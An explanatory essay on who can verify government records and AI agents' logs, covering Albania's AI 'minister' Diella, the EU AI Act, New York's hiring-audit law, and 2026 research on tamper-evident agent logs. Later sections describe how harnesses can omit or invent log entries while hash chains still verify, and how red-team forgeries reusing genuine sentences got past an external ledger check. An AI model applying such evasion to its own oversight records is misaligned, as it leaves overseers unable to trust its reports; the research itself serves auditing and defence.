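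Guatemala's reparations files carry a similar risk. They contain accounts of sexual abuse, murder and forced recruitment, and a future government friendlier to the army could learn from them who had accused whom. Publishing only hashes does not remove the danger, because a computer can reverse the hash of a 12-digit ID number by hashing every possible number and looking for a match. An archive can prevent this by mixing a long secret number into each hash, then destroying the secret and the file when the person recorded needs protection. But an official could also destroy them to protect a colleague.

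In 1990, Germans destroyed the Stasi's card index of people who had entered and left the country. The Bundesarchiv considers this consistent with generally accepted data protection rules, unlike the destruction of the foreign intelligence files, which interim political bodies approved under pressure. In both cases somebody had to judge whose interests the files served. Under a system that forbids all deletion, no future government could act on such a judgement by destroying files.

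There is therefore a good case for keeping tamper-proof records of payments, contracts and land transfers for later readers, provided that full copies are stored abroad and somebody pays to maintain them. The case is weak for logs of citizens' identity checks, which could help a persecutor more than a court. With land, a prosecution may come too late, but an owner's children might still use the record to get the parcel back if the law allows their claim. The prospect of such a claim would have done little to deter the registrar.

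## Who certifies the AI agents that governments deploy?

Governments have started to give AI agents some of the work that officials like the registrar do. An agent can log every step it takes, and the body that runs it can offer the log as evidence of good conduct. But somebody first has to decide whether the agent is fit for the job, and often that is the body that wants to use it.

Nearly all members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, have adopted AI in government in some form. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes a shift from tools that answer questions to systems that plan their own steps and use other software to reach a goal. The group's members come from governments in different parts of the world and expect agents to develop differently in each, but they agree that capabilities are growing faster than the arrangements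 needed to keep these systems safe and trustworthy.

### Working agents and announced ones

In September 2025 Ukraine's digital ministry added an AI agent, Diia.AI, to Diia, the state's online portal for public services. When a citizen asks for a certificate of income in a chat, the agent orders it, and the certificate arrives in the citizen's account. The ministry also vouches for the agent, which probably does little harm here, because people know roughly what they earned, so they can spot a wrong figure and have a reason to complain. A firm that loses a contract because an agent marked down its bid would know much less about what went wrong.

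In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced a target of moving half of its government's sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. The emirate of Abu Dhabi had already added a narrower feature to its TAMM app in October 2025 that renews licences and pays bills for users who authorise it. They can check whether a bill was paid. If agents come to run half of a government, checking them will take much more work, and in a country without political parties few people could safely publish what they found.

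Albania announced an AI assistant for each of 83 members of parliament. The assistants would transcribe sessions, brief members on what they had missed and suggest replies in debates. The government expected them to be running by the end of 2026, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*. Albania's best-known AI announcement concerned tenders.

### A chatbot becomes a minister

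Albania had some reason to be confident in its digital services. By its own count, it had put 95% of its public services on a single portal, e-Albania (cited in Brojka, 2026, *AI in public Procurement*). In January 2025 the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) added a chatbot called Diella to the portal to guide people through these services.

On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented the AI system Diella as a member of the new cabinet. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), Diella would assess every bid objectively and help make Albania "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption". A week later Diella's avatar addressed parliament from a large screen while opposition members protested. The government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable.

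Software that evaluates bids has no family ties to bidders and cannot be threatened. If it applies the same criteria to every bid, a corrupt evaluator can no longer reject the cheapest firm over a missing form. But people choose the criteria, supply the data and maintain the software, and a bribed person can still influence the result through any of these.

The title of minister did not make the software answerable for anything. Karaj (2026) reports in *How "Diella" was used by Kremlin propaganda to spread disinformation* that the president's decree on the virtual minister was an addition to the decree appointing Edi Rama as prime minister. In Bovens's terms, Rama is the actor, and parliament or a court would have to question him.

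The actor Anila Bisha has already gone to court, seeking €1 million in damages. She says she licensed her face and voice for one year, and only for the chatbot. The government says her claim has no basis. Her lawyer's argument relies on the contract she signed in December 2024, so she does not depend on the government's account of what it was allowed to do.

### The arrests at AKSHI

AKSHI runs e-Albania and oversees Diella. On 16 December 2025 SPAK, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecution office, acted against eight people in a case about AKSHI's tenders. The agency's director and deputy director were placed under house arrest. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports the allegation that a criminal group fixed which companies would win and used intimidation and violence to make competitors withdraw their appeals.

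By August 2026 the case covered 19 purchases worth up to about €59 million combined, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). Police arrested the last wanted suspect on 26 August. A court had approved the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, though an appeals court later overturned part of what prosecutors had requested.

These accusations are unproven. When the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, investigated the case, prosecutors had charged the director, the deputy director and two owners of technology companies, but had not indicted any of them. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises that investigation and adds that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. Nothing in the case suggests that anyone tampered with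 Diella.

The case does affect how much assurance a log from AKSHI would give. Prosecutors suspect that the group had a technology entrepreneur kidnapped and threatened with death to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. If the allegation is true, he was well placed to read the tenders, as many losing bidders are, until the group made it unsafe for him. The investigation also reached a senior crime investigator in the Tirana police, where a frightened bidder might have gone for help.

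Some of the purchases were classified as state secrets, so outsiders could not have examined them however good the records were. Prosecutors also accuse three businessmen of issuing fictitious invoices and taking part in tenders as sham competitors. In a procurement database, a sham bid is a false entry that looks like evidence of healthy competition, and an AI scoring the bids would have scored it along with the others.

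This complicates one of the government's better arguments. Rama points out that only 23.5% of Albanian contracts had a single bidder, against an average of 32.3% in the European Union, and that contracts awarded without a prior notice fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. SIGMA, a body that assesses public administration for the EU, gave Albania's procurement 81 points out of 100, the highest score in the region. These are real achievements if the bidders were genuine competitors, but counting bidders does not show whether two of them belong to the same people.

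Prosecutors opened the case, and Diella had no part in it. SPAK has also pursued a former president, the mayor of Tirana and a deputy prime minister, so Albania has at least one reader with power and apparently the will to use it. SPAK is an institution of prosecutors and detectives that took years to build, and the AI project did not create it.

Stories that Diella itself took bribes are false. In early December 2025 a Croatian satirical site joked that Diella had been arrested for accepting 14 bitcoins. Pravda, a network of sites that automatically republishes pro-Kremlin material, carried the joke as news on 5 December, eleven days before the AKSHI arrests. The speaker of Russia's lower house then told President Putin about it as a warning about AI. Karaj describes how the network later mixed the joke with reports of the real investigation, which made the invented part look more credible.

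### What AI does in Albanian procurement now

Ministers' statements in the autumn of 2026 are hard to reconcile:

| Date | Speaker | What the government said about AI in procurement |
|---|---|---|
| September | Economy minister Delina Ibrahimaj | It aims to introduce AI by autumn of next year, meaning 2027 |
| 7 October | Ibrahimaj | AI should come into use this autumn |
| 10 November | Rama, in Paris | It aims for procurement done entirely by AI |
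| 17 November | Rama | It is ready to start building the new system, and people will still decide |

The government's own account, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, gives the September date, and Koha Jonë's *Ibrahimaj* (2026) gives the October one. The headline of the September text gives only "next autumn", so part of the conflict may be confusion over which autumn the minister meant. Aleksi (2026) reported the Paris speech for the public broadcaster in *IA do të jetë ndryshim loje*.

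In a speech on 17 November 2026, Rama said that Albania was ready to begin building the new electronic procurement system and that Diella was being prepared to offer solutions for each stage, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. An AI that evaluates Albanian tenders was therefore still a plan. Shehu (2026) had reached a similar view in February in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, writing that Diella technically remained a chatbot. An IT expert she interviewed knew of no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker.

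Some foreign observers mistook the announcement of the system for the system itself. In December 2025, analysts at the German Council on Foreign Relations credited the AI ministry with making tender decisions more efficient and impartial, according to Koha's *Shqipëria krijoi Diellën për ta luftuar korrupsionin*. It is hard to identify any decisions they could have meant.

The plan itself is now fairly detailed. Local experts wrote 450 pages of technical specifications, and the World Bank reviewed them and raised no objection, according to the Albanian Government's record of a 2026 press conference. The system would work roughly like this:

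1. It researches the market, drafts the technical specifications and calculates the maximum price.
2. It collects each firm's documents from more than 40 public registers into a virtual file, which the firm opens with one click.
3. It publishes the notice in the EU's standard format, at the same time on the EU's own tender site.
4. It reviews and evaluates the offers.
5. It monitors the contract.

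The second step should stop clerks from losing a firm's certificate or inventing a defect in it, and it spares honest firms much paperwork. But a false entry in any of the 40 registers would pass straight into the evaluation. The third step gives outsiders a copy of each notice that nobody in Tirana can secretly edit. The fourth step leaves outsiders the least evidence, and it is the one a corrupt official would most want to influence.

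Rama answers that losing bidders will be able to check the process by hand, sheet by sheet, and that the decision "will again be a human's", as Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* quotes him. He is right to think first of the losers. A manual check should work well for rules that a loser can apply again, such as "the firm with the lowest price that holds these three certificates wins". It will work less well where the software judges the quality of a written proposal. The promise of a human decision is also less reassuring than it sounds, because if officials nearly always accept the software's ranking, their signature adds little scrutiny, and if they often depart from it, the old opportunities for bribery return.

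At that press conference, Rama named no outside body that would test the finished system. The World Bank approved the specifications, which describe what the builders should make. The United Nations procurement office, UNOPS, has agreed to advise the state's central purchasing body for six months. Part of AKSHI's work is moving to Albanian Digital Solutions, a new, wholly state-owned company that will recruit specialists for the project. This may move Diella out of an agency under investigation, but the government would still be assessing its own product.

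Albania's election commission has been more cautious with smaller tools. In the 2025 elections it ran AI helplines nationwide and a small pilot in polling stations. According to a profile by Arizona State University, a pilot must pass an evaluation before the commission's own regulatory body formally approves the technical standards. The approval still comes from inside the institution, but the approvers are at least not the people who built the tool, and they decide after a trial. Brojka argues in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, a brief for the European Movement in Albania, that with Diella the country's ambition has outpaced the legal, institutional and technical foundations for accountable AI.

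### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030 and would then have to apply the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that sorts AI systems by risk. Among the systems it permits, the Act sets the strictest requirements for those it classes as high-risk. An annex lists these uses, which include deciding who gets public benefits, screening job applicants, and several tasks in policing, border control and the courts.

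Public procurement is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so an agent that scored bids for road contracts would normally escape the high-risk duties, even though billions might depend on it. The legislators wanted to protect people's safety and fundamental rights, which are not usually at stake when a construction firm loses a tender.

For systems that are on the list, the Act mostly relies on self-certification. Suppose a city builds an agent that decides claims for housing benefit. Because the city developed the system and uses it under its own name, it counts as the *provider*, the party responsible for showing that the system meets the rules. It is also the *deployer*, the party that uses it. The city would then do the following:

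1. Check that its quality management meets the Act's requirements.
2. Compare its technical documentation with the rules on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight.
3. Confirm that it designed the system as the documentation describes.
4. Sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark that also appears on toys and kettles, and register the system in an EU database.

No outside assessor takes part in any of these steps. Biometric systems are the main exception on the list, but even their providers can often assess themselves if they have fully followed official European standards. When AI is part of a product that already needs an outside inspection, as many medical devices do, that inspection also covers the AI.

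The Act limits outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers had plenty of experience with product safety but little with the risks of AI in welfare or hiring. A compulsory inspection by somebody who doesn't understand the system might produce little more than a certificate. Self-assessment also requires providers to document things they might never have examined otherwise.

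A provider can also conclude that its system is not high-risk even though it performs a listed task, for example because it does only a narrow procedural job or does preparatory work for an assessment that a person then makes. The provider must document and register this conclusion. A system that profiles individuals is always high-risk. For other systems, the provider's claim that a person really makes the decision can remove nearly all the duties, and at the start only the provider can tell whether the claim is true.

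Public bodies have additional duties. Before first using most high-risk systems, they must assess the likely effects on people's fundamental rights and notify the national supervisor of the result. They must register their use of the system, and they may not use one that its provider has failed to register. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and tell individuals when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

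### Who can demand the logs

High-risk systems must record events automatically throughout their lives. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. The provider must keep the technical documentation and the signed declaration for ten years. Someone checking three years later would probably find the city's declaration that its agent was accurate, but might find no record of what the agent had done. Six months is the maximum for Aadhaar's logs, by contrast.

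The Act's article on logs does not require anyone to make later changes detectable. Hashing and anchoring are allowed but optional. The right to see the logs is much narrower than the duty to keep them:

| Who asks | What the Act lets them obtain |
|---|---|
| National market surveillance authority | Logs and documentation and, under conditions, training data and source code |
| Public body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality commission | Documentation that it needs for its work |
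| Person affected by a decision | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Journalist, rival firm or campaign group | The public part of the EU database |

A claimant whom the agent turns down can also complain to the surveillance authority. Data protection law may get her the log entries about herself, but not those of other claimants, so she couldn't show that the agent treats people like her worse than others. The surveillance authority could, because it has access to the logs, and the Act requires it to be independent and to have enough skilled staff. However, each country designates its own authority, and many missed the August 2025 deadline.

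A company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each member state decides whether and how far to fine its own public authorities. A state with weak oversight could therefore adopt the whole Act, exempt its ministries from fines, and comply. The authority enforcing the Act could still order a ministry to withdraw a system, which may matter more than a fine that moves money between public accounts.

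None of these duties binds a city yet. They were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year and moved the date to 2 December 2027. AI inside regulated products has until 2 August 2028. Systems that public authorities use before the rules begin have until 2 August 2030, unless somebody significantly changes the design first. Supporters of the delay argued, correctly, that the technical standards providers need for self-assessment were not ready. The delay also means that there will be no evidence for some years on how well the EU's self-assessment works.

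### Missing audits in New York

Older schemes that rely on self-reporting already offer some evidence. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers employers who use software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An independent auditor must test the software for bias each year, and the employer must publish a summary and tell applicants that it uses the software.

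The main measure is the *impact ratio*, the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the most-selected group. If the software puts forward 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 / 50, or 0.6. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, so a published ratio of 0.6 would help a rejected applicant's lawyer.

For *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule human judgement. An employer that concludes its recruiters make the decisions has no duty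 to publish anything, so an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers itself exempt or is ignoring the law. The title refers to this uncertainty.

New York's law requires more than the EU's because the auditor must be independent. But the employer chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. Auditors also review only employers who have decided the law applies to them.

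Enforcement depended largely on complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits the city's agencies, reported that the responsible department had received two complaints in two years. When the department looked at 32 companies, it identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three quarters of the calls did not reach the right department.

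On paper, a first violation costs up to $500 and each later one up to $1,500. Every day of unlawful use counts separately, so 100 days could cost an employer $149,000. But a rejected applicant seldom knows that software screened her unless the employer tells her, and a non-compliant employer doesn't. The comptroller's auditors made their findings because they investigated without waiting for a complaint.

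### Public registers in Australia and Britain

Australia requires most national government agencies to publish a statement on how they use AI. The policy took effect in September 2024, and the statements were due by the end of February 2025. Each agency writes its own and reviews it every year. The policy does not cover Defence or the intelligence agencies.

Researchers at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, an Australian university network, later searched the websites of 224 agencies. They easily found statements for only 29, and a deeper search turned up 101. Not all 224 were required to publish one, so the gap overstates how many failed to comply. Still, few citizens will find a statement that trained researchers had to search hard for. The statements also describe only in general terms why an agency uses AI and how it monitors the results, so a person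 whose application failed cannot tell from them whether a particular tool was involved.

Britain's scheme records each tool separately, which makes it more useful to such a person. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public body fills in a form that covers what the tool does, which data it uses, who oversees it and what risks the body sees. The government made this compulsory for its departments in February 2024, through a policy that carries no penalty. In November 2024 the *Guardian* reported that no department had registered a tool since the rule took effect. More records followed, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 as of January 2025.

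At the end of 2024, the official register held nine records, while the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had its own list of at least 55 automated tools in British public bodies. The charity acted as a second record-keeper, and comparing its list with the register revealed the omissions. Somebody who read only the register would have found nine truthful entries and no sign that anything was missing.

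The charity also obtained a test that the Department for Work and Pensions had run on its own software. The software picked out claims for advances of Universal Credit, the main welfare benefit, for fraud checks. The department found that the software selected people at significantly different rates depending on their age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had tested its software competently, and a person still made the final decision on each claim. But it had not published the results, and had told the public that it saw no immediate concerns about discrimination. The charity got the analysis through the Freedom of Information Act, which gives outsiders a legal right to request information and appeal a refusal to an independent commissioner.

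## What can an AI agent's own log establish?

Albania's government has promised that Diella's decisions will be auditable, and the EU's AI Act will require every high-risk system to keep a log. In both cases the body that runs the agent will also hold the log. Before relying on the log, an outsider needs to know how it is created.

### Who writes the log

A language model on its own only produces text. A program called the *harness* lets it act. Suppose a ministry uses an agent to score bids for a school roof. The harness sends the model its instructions and a bid. The model replies with a request, perhaps to look up the bidder's tax certificate. The harness does the lookup, sends back the result, and repeats this for each request until the model returns a score, which the harness submits to the procurement portal. Along the way, the harness writes the messages and lookups to a file, which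 is the agent's log.

The ministry, or a contractor it pays, runs the harness and can change its code. The log is therefore the ministry's own account of what its agent did, even if no official wrote any of it.

An agent's log may still record its work much more fully than officials record theirs. A human evaluator who favours a cousin's firm leaves a score sheet, and a phone call from the minister leaves no record. To make an agent favour the same firm, somebody has to change its instructions, its scoring criteria or the documents it receives. A harness that logs everything it sends to the model will log the change too, unless somebody alters the harness or the log.

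### Sealing the log

Most of the logging proposals of 2026 try to prevent later changes to the log, using the hash chains and anchors that land registries have tried. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, proposed a common format. Each entry gives the agent's identity and software version, the time, the type of action and its outcome, and the hash of the previous entry. The agent can also sign entries with its own key. For privacy, the entries contain hashes of inputs and outputs instead of the text, so an auditor also needs the original bids and replies to understand a decision.

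*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) adds a public blockchain. For each action, the software records what the model proposed, which rules the system checked, who approved the action, what ran and what changed as a result. It groups the entries into batches and writes one 32-byte hash per batch to the blockchain. With batches of 100, anchoring 100,000 actions would cost about $2.30 on a cheap network built on Ethereum. At 50 logged steps per bid, that covers 2,000 bids. In a test log of 10,000 entries, the software detected every edit, deletion and reordering that the researchers tried. It also detected every attempt to present a different version of the log, which it could not do without the blockchain.

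Blockchain anchoring is most useful when the parties to a dispute don't trust each other's computers. A foreign contractor who loses a tender doesn't need to have agreed with the ministry on a neutral record-keeper. Once the ministry hands over an entry and its proof, the contractor can check both against the public chain. But Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, and if an action bypasses the recording software, nothing in the log reveals it.

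Logs can also lose entries by accident. Suppose the control software permits the agent to submit a score, and a moment later the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of data. After the restart the chain is shorter, but it still verifies. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested software that writes the entry before it gives permission, and gives no permission if it cannot write. Shaw crashed, froze or cut off parts of this system in 13 ways, over 70 runs and about 156,000 requests. Every permission it gave was on record. In a weaker version, which confirmed entries before they were safely on disk, crashes erased seven permissions already given, and every chain still verified. The stronger version protects against breakdowns, but Shaw does not address dishonest operators. Its log also lists permissions rather than actions, and some permissions arrived too late for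 the agent to use.

Deliberate omission is harder to prevent. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, makes every action pass through a small trusted program that records it, so the agent cannot act without leaving a record. The design is for people who run agents on their own computers and want an honest account of what the agents did. It does not protect against anyone with full administrator rights, who could stop the program, change the stored data and rebuild the hash tree. The administrator of a home computer is usually the person who wants the honest account, but a ministry's administrators work for the body under suspicion.

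*HANSARD* (2026) deals better with omissions. It places separate recorders at five points that an agent can hardly avoid, including every call to the model and every use of a tool. The recorders keep their signing keys in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's administrator cannot easily read or alter. They number their entries, so a missing entry leaves a visible gap. *HANSARD* assumes that the agent has no unmonitored channels, which is a strong assumption in an office. An official could bypass the recorders by scoring a bid by hand and submitting it under the agent's account.

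More designs are being developed. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a data format meant to help demonstrate that a record truthfully represents an agent's behaviour. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes records that link a user's intent to the permissions and actions that followed. Another IETF draft, Shaw reports, acknowledges that "no check of records can answer" whether every relevant action produced a record.

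### What a checkable claim has to name

Suppose the ministry tells a suspicious bidder, "An official approves every score our agent gives." Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argue that nobody can check such a claim until it specifies the policy, the scope, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. They adapt the idea from accountants, who ask before accepting a job whether they will be able to get the evidence. The organisation must set these terms before the verdict so that it cannot later narrow the claim to fit what the auditor found.

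Their own example is a firm whose agent emails documents. Reworked for the roof tenders, the ministry's claim might look like this:

- **Policy:** Rule 7, version 3. Before a score reaches the procurement portal, a signed-in official must approve that number of points for that bid, identified by the hash of the bid file. One approval may cover a list of bids.
- **Scope:** Every score the agent submitted in March.
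- **Records and writers:** The agent's log, written by the ministry's harness. The approval log, written by a server at the civil service agency. The portal's log, written by the company that runs the portal.
- **Decision rule:** One score without an approval refutes the claim, provided the approval log is complete. To confirm the claim, the auditor needs evidence of every score and a matching approval for each. Otherwise the verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record.

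An auditor who examines March could then find any of the following:

| Evidence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's settings, which require approval | Undecidable | Settings don't show what the agent did |
| Bid 19: all three logs match on the file and the 78 points, with approval four seconds before the portal received the score | This score followed the rule | Separate writers agree |
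| Bid 23: the agent's log shows that an official clicked "OK" in the agent's chat window, and the portal received 41 points, but the complete approval log has no entry | The claim is false | Only the agent's own software recorded the click, which is not an approval under Rule 7 |
| Bid 31: the agent's log names no approval, and the server lost that hour's records | Undecidable | An official may have approved the score |
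| A signed log that verifies and lists three scores, when the portal received four | Undecidable for the fourth score | The agent may have bypassed the log, the log may have dropped an entry, or an official may have used the agent's account |

Bid 23 is enough to refute the claim about March, but it doesn't show what the official meant by clicking. A proper approval would not have shown whether the official had read the bid.

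The ministry also has to log the right details. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, showed that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. An IETF draft on agent identity lists seven fields as the minimum for an audit log. According to Zhao and colleagues, these include the action the agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email. A log that met only this minimum could show that the agent had submitted a score, but not what the score was.

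### Why signatures cannot confirm compliance

Zhao and colleagues also prove that an organisation's own records are never enough to confirm a claim of this kind if the organisation could have left something out. Their proof assumes that the ministry may omit actions from its log, and that outside record-keepers are accurate and beyond its control. The proof covers only methods of checking that never give a wrong verdict.

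The claim that an official approved every score the agent gave in March is true if the agent scored only bids A and B and an official approved both scores. It is false if the agent also scored bid C without approval. If the harness left C out of the log and no outside record mentions it, the auditor has the same entries in both cases and must reach the same verdict. Either "true" or "false" would be wrong in one of the cases, so a method that never gives a wrong verdict has to answer "undecidable".

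Signatures can't distinguish the two versions, because the harness signs the same two entries in both. The hash chain and the hash on the blockchain are also the same. Numbering the entries doesn't help if the ministry's own software assigns the numbers, because A and B get numbers 1 and 2 in both versions.

The same reasoning works for any month and any number of bids. Even if the agent complied, the same records could have come from a month with one additional, unapproved score that nobody logged. A method that confirmed compliance from those records would be wrong about that other month. So whenever the ministry could have hidden a violation without changing any independent record, no sound method can confirm that its agent complied.

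Refuting the claim is much easier than confirming it. An auditor has to account for every score to confirm it, but a bidder can refute it with one unapproved score and a complete approval log. The portal's log shows that bid 23 received a score, and the complete approval log contains no approval for it. These two records are enough to show that the claim is false, even if other records are missing.

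Auditors of company accounts don't usually demand this kind of certainty. They check samples and tolerate errors too small to matter, practices that Zhao and colleagues leave aside. An auditor who believes the ministry's staff would have found it hard to drop entries could reasonably give the log some weight. But that weight comes from what the auditor knows about the staff, and in a weak-oversight state the staff's honesty is usually the question in dispute.

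### Falsified records that passed their own check

The proof shows what is possible but doesn't measure how often logs mislead people in practice. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated how often this happens with agents that write and repair software. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's statements about its own conduct do not prove what it did.

An audit of the source code of sixteen agent frameworks found that in every one, only the harness wrote the record, and an outsider could not check it without trusting the harness. Three kept a log that the harness only added to, and one of these included a checksum that the harness computed itself. The other thirteen had neither. A language model did the audit and had to quote the line of code behind each verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave the remaining framework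 partial credit. No human rechecked these verdicts, and the audit covered only frameworks with public code, so a commercial system used by a ministry might work differently.

The researchers then added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a programming harness, and made aider falsify the record as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not written. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

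Some records had unplanned gaps. SWE-agent, another widely used harness, accepts one tool request at a time. If the model sends three at once, the harness refuses them, asks for one, and records neither the requests nor the refusal. It refused replies for this reason, or for one other, in 19 of its 28 runs with one of the models. A procurement agent with the same fault could ask for three registry checks on a bidder and leave a log that shows one, with no sign of the original request.

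Dai and colleagues next tested whether careful readers could tell when a record had been altered. They made one change to each of 115 records, removing a passage, rewriting one (for example, turning a failed test into a passed one) or inventing one. Three AI models and a panel of 20 human volunteers read the altered copies and the originals without knowing which was which.

| Reader | Altered records it called altered | Clean records it called altered |
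|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human volunteers, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but only by also suspecting two in five unaltered records. The researchers had chosen changes so subtle that a strong model could not tell the altered copy from the original when shown both, so cruder changes might be easier to catch. Omissions were particularly hard to spot. When asked whether records were faithful, Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, along with 5 of the 13 unaltered ones. DeepSeek suspected a larger share of the unaltered records than of the incomplete ones.

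The models were good at a different task, naming the software fault. They did so correctly in 74 to 91% of runs when they had the record, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the finished code. But they overestimated how much of their evidence rested on something other than the agent's own words. Gemini described 96% of the passages it quoted this way, when the true share was 41%. A reader can therefore give a correct and convincing explanation of what happened without checking whether the record is complete.

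### A ledger outside the harness

A harness has to call the model and act on files and programs, so Dai and colleagues put a logger at both places, outside the harness's control. The logger kept its own ledger of every request to the model, every reply, every program that started and every file that changed. A short script then compared this ledger with the harness's record. Entries found only in the ledger had been omitted from the record, and entries found only in the record had been invented or changed.

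The comparison detected all 28 falsified runs whose hash chains had passed verification. In the fairest test, the researchers fixed every rule before the records existed and used a model from a company whose models they had not yet run. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 clean records. In 15 of those 84, it correctly reported missing tool calls, which SWE-agent had left out.

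In an earlier round, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of the 115 clean records under the exceptions the researchers had named in advance. Most of these false alarms had the same harmless cause, and only one remained after the researchers widened the exceptions. A ministry's agent would probably need a similar period of adjustment.

They also gave the rules and the ledger to an AI model and asked it to invent entries that would get past the comparison. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded, because the comparison checked only whether the sentence had occurred. In a bid evaluation, for example, somebody could copy "the firm meets all the requirements" from one bidder's assessment to another's. A one-line change stopped such attempts but caused false alarms on two of 21 clean records.

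In the hardest case, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before the model read it, so the false result appeared in both the record and the ledger's copy of the conversation. The other half of the ledger exposed the change because it held the failure that the test program reported when it ended. A harness could similarly mislead a procurement agent by replacing a bidder's valid tax certificate with an expired one before the model read it. Only a record from the tax office or the bidder's own copy would expose the swap.

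These experiments covered 14 programming tasks that lasted at most seven minutes each, with an honest operator running the ledger. They show that an independent second writer can expose false entries that neither a seal nor a careful reader catches, but they don't address how to find such a writer in a government.

### Who could keep the other record in a ministry

The treasury's payment system is an obvious record to check the agent's log against. A contractor cannot collect money without an entry there, so an agent that awards contracts cannot hide one that the state pays for. Matching payments against the log would reveal awards that the log omits, but nothing about the losing firms, which make most of the complaints about scoring.

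Each bidder has a copy of its offer and of every message it received, and together the bidders could reconstruct much of a tender. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes a way to make such copies count as evidence. Whoever receives a message from an agent signs a receipt for it and publishes the receipt in a public log, encrypted so that only the agent's owner can read it. Each receipt takes about half a millisecond to create and less than half a kilobyte to store. If the agent belonged to a ministry, only the ministry could read the receipts, so the scheme would have to change. If the bidders encrypted them for an auditor instead, the auditor could read receipts that the ministry could neither forge nor remove.

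Figuera's scheme needs at least one honest recipient, and Figuera says nobody had adopted it in 2026. Companies that submit sham bids would sign whatever suited the winner. An agent that scores a bid without sending any message produces no receipt. If the allegations about AKSHI's tenders are true, an honest bidder might also have good reason not to disclose a receipt.

If the ministry rents its model from a company abroad, the company may keep a copy of every request. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of all 708 calls in one set of runs, and the copies matched the ledger byte for byte. A foreign company has less to fear from the minister than a local bidder does, but the ministry is still its customer. An auditor would also need a contract or a court order to get the copies. If the ministry runs a downloadable model on its own machines, there is no provider to keep a copy.

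A foreign auditor would have more power to ask questions than any of these, but might not have better evidence. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading an auditor's independence partly by the records it uses, and calls an audit that relies on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence". An auditor who visits once a year and reads the ministry's signed log is in the position of the auditor in the proof. To do better, the auditor would have to run the outside ledger, with every call to the model passing through its own server. The portal could then refuse any score without the auditor's signature, much as browsers refuse certificates that lack promises from public logs. A development bank that paid for the roofs could make this a condition of the loan, if the government would let a foreign body see its bids as they arrived.

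### When the ministry controls the other record too

In many governments, the portal, the approval server and the treasury all answer to the same cabinet. If the minister can order all three to change their entries, they no longer count as independent writers, and the proof applies again. Somebody can then add the missing approval for bid 23 to the approval log, or delete the score from the portal's log. Dai and colleagues accept the same limit for their ledger. If nobody else has a copy and the operator rewrites it, the ledger only compares the operator's records with each other.

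Several record-keepers still make a cover-up harder, because more people must take part. Suppose each of three offices has a 20% chance of refusing or leaking an order to falsify the records. If they decided independently, all three would obey about 51% of the time (0.8³), compared with 80% for a single office. Officials whom the same minister can fire probably don't decide independently, so the real gain is likely to be smaller. Anchoring helps because the offices would have to agree on a false version before each published its next hash.

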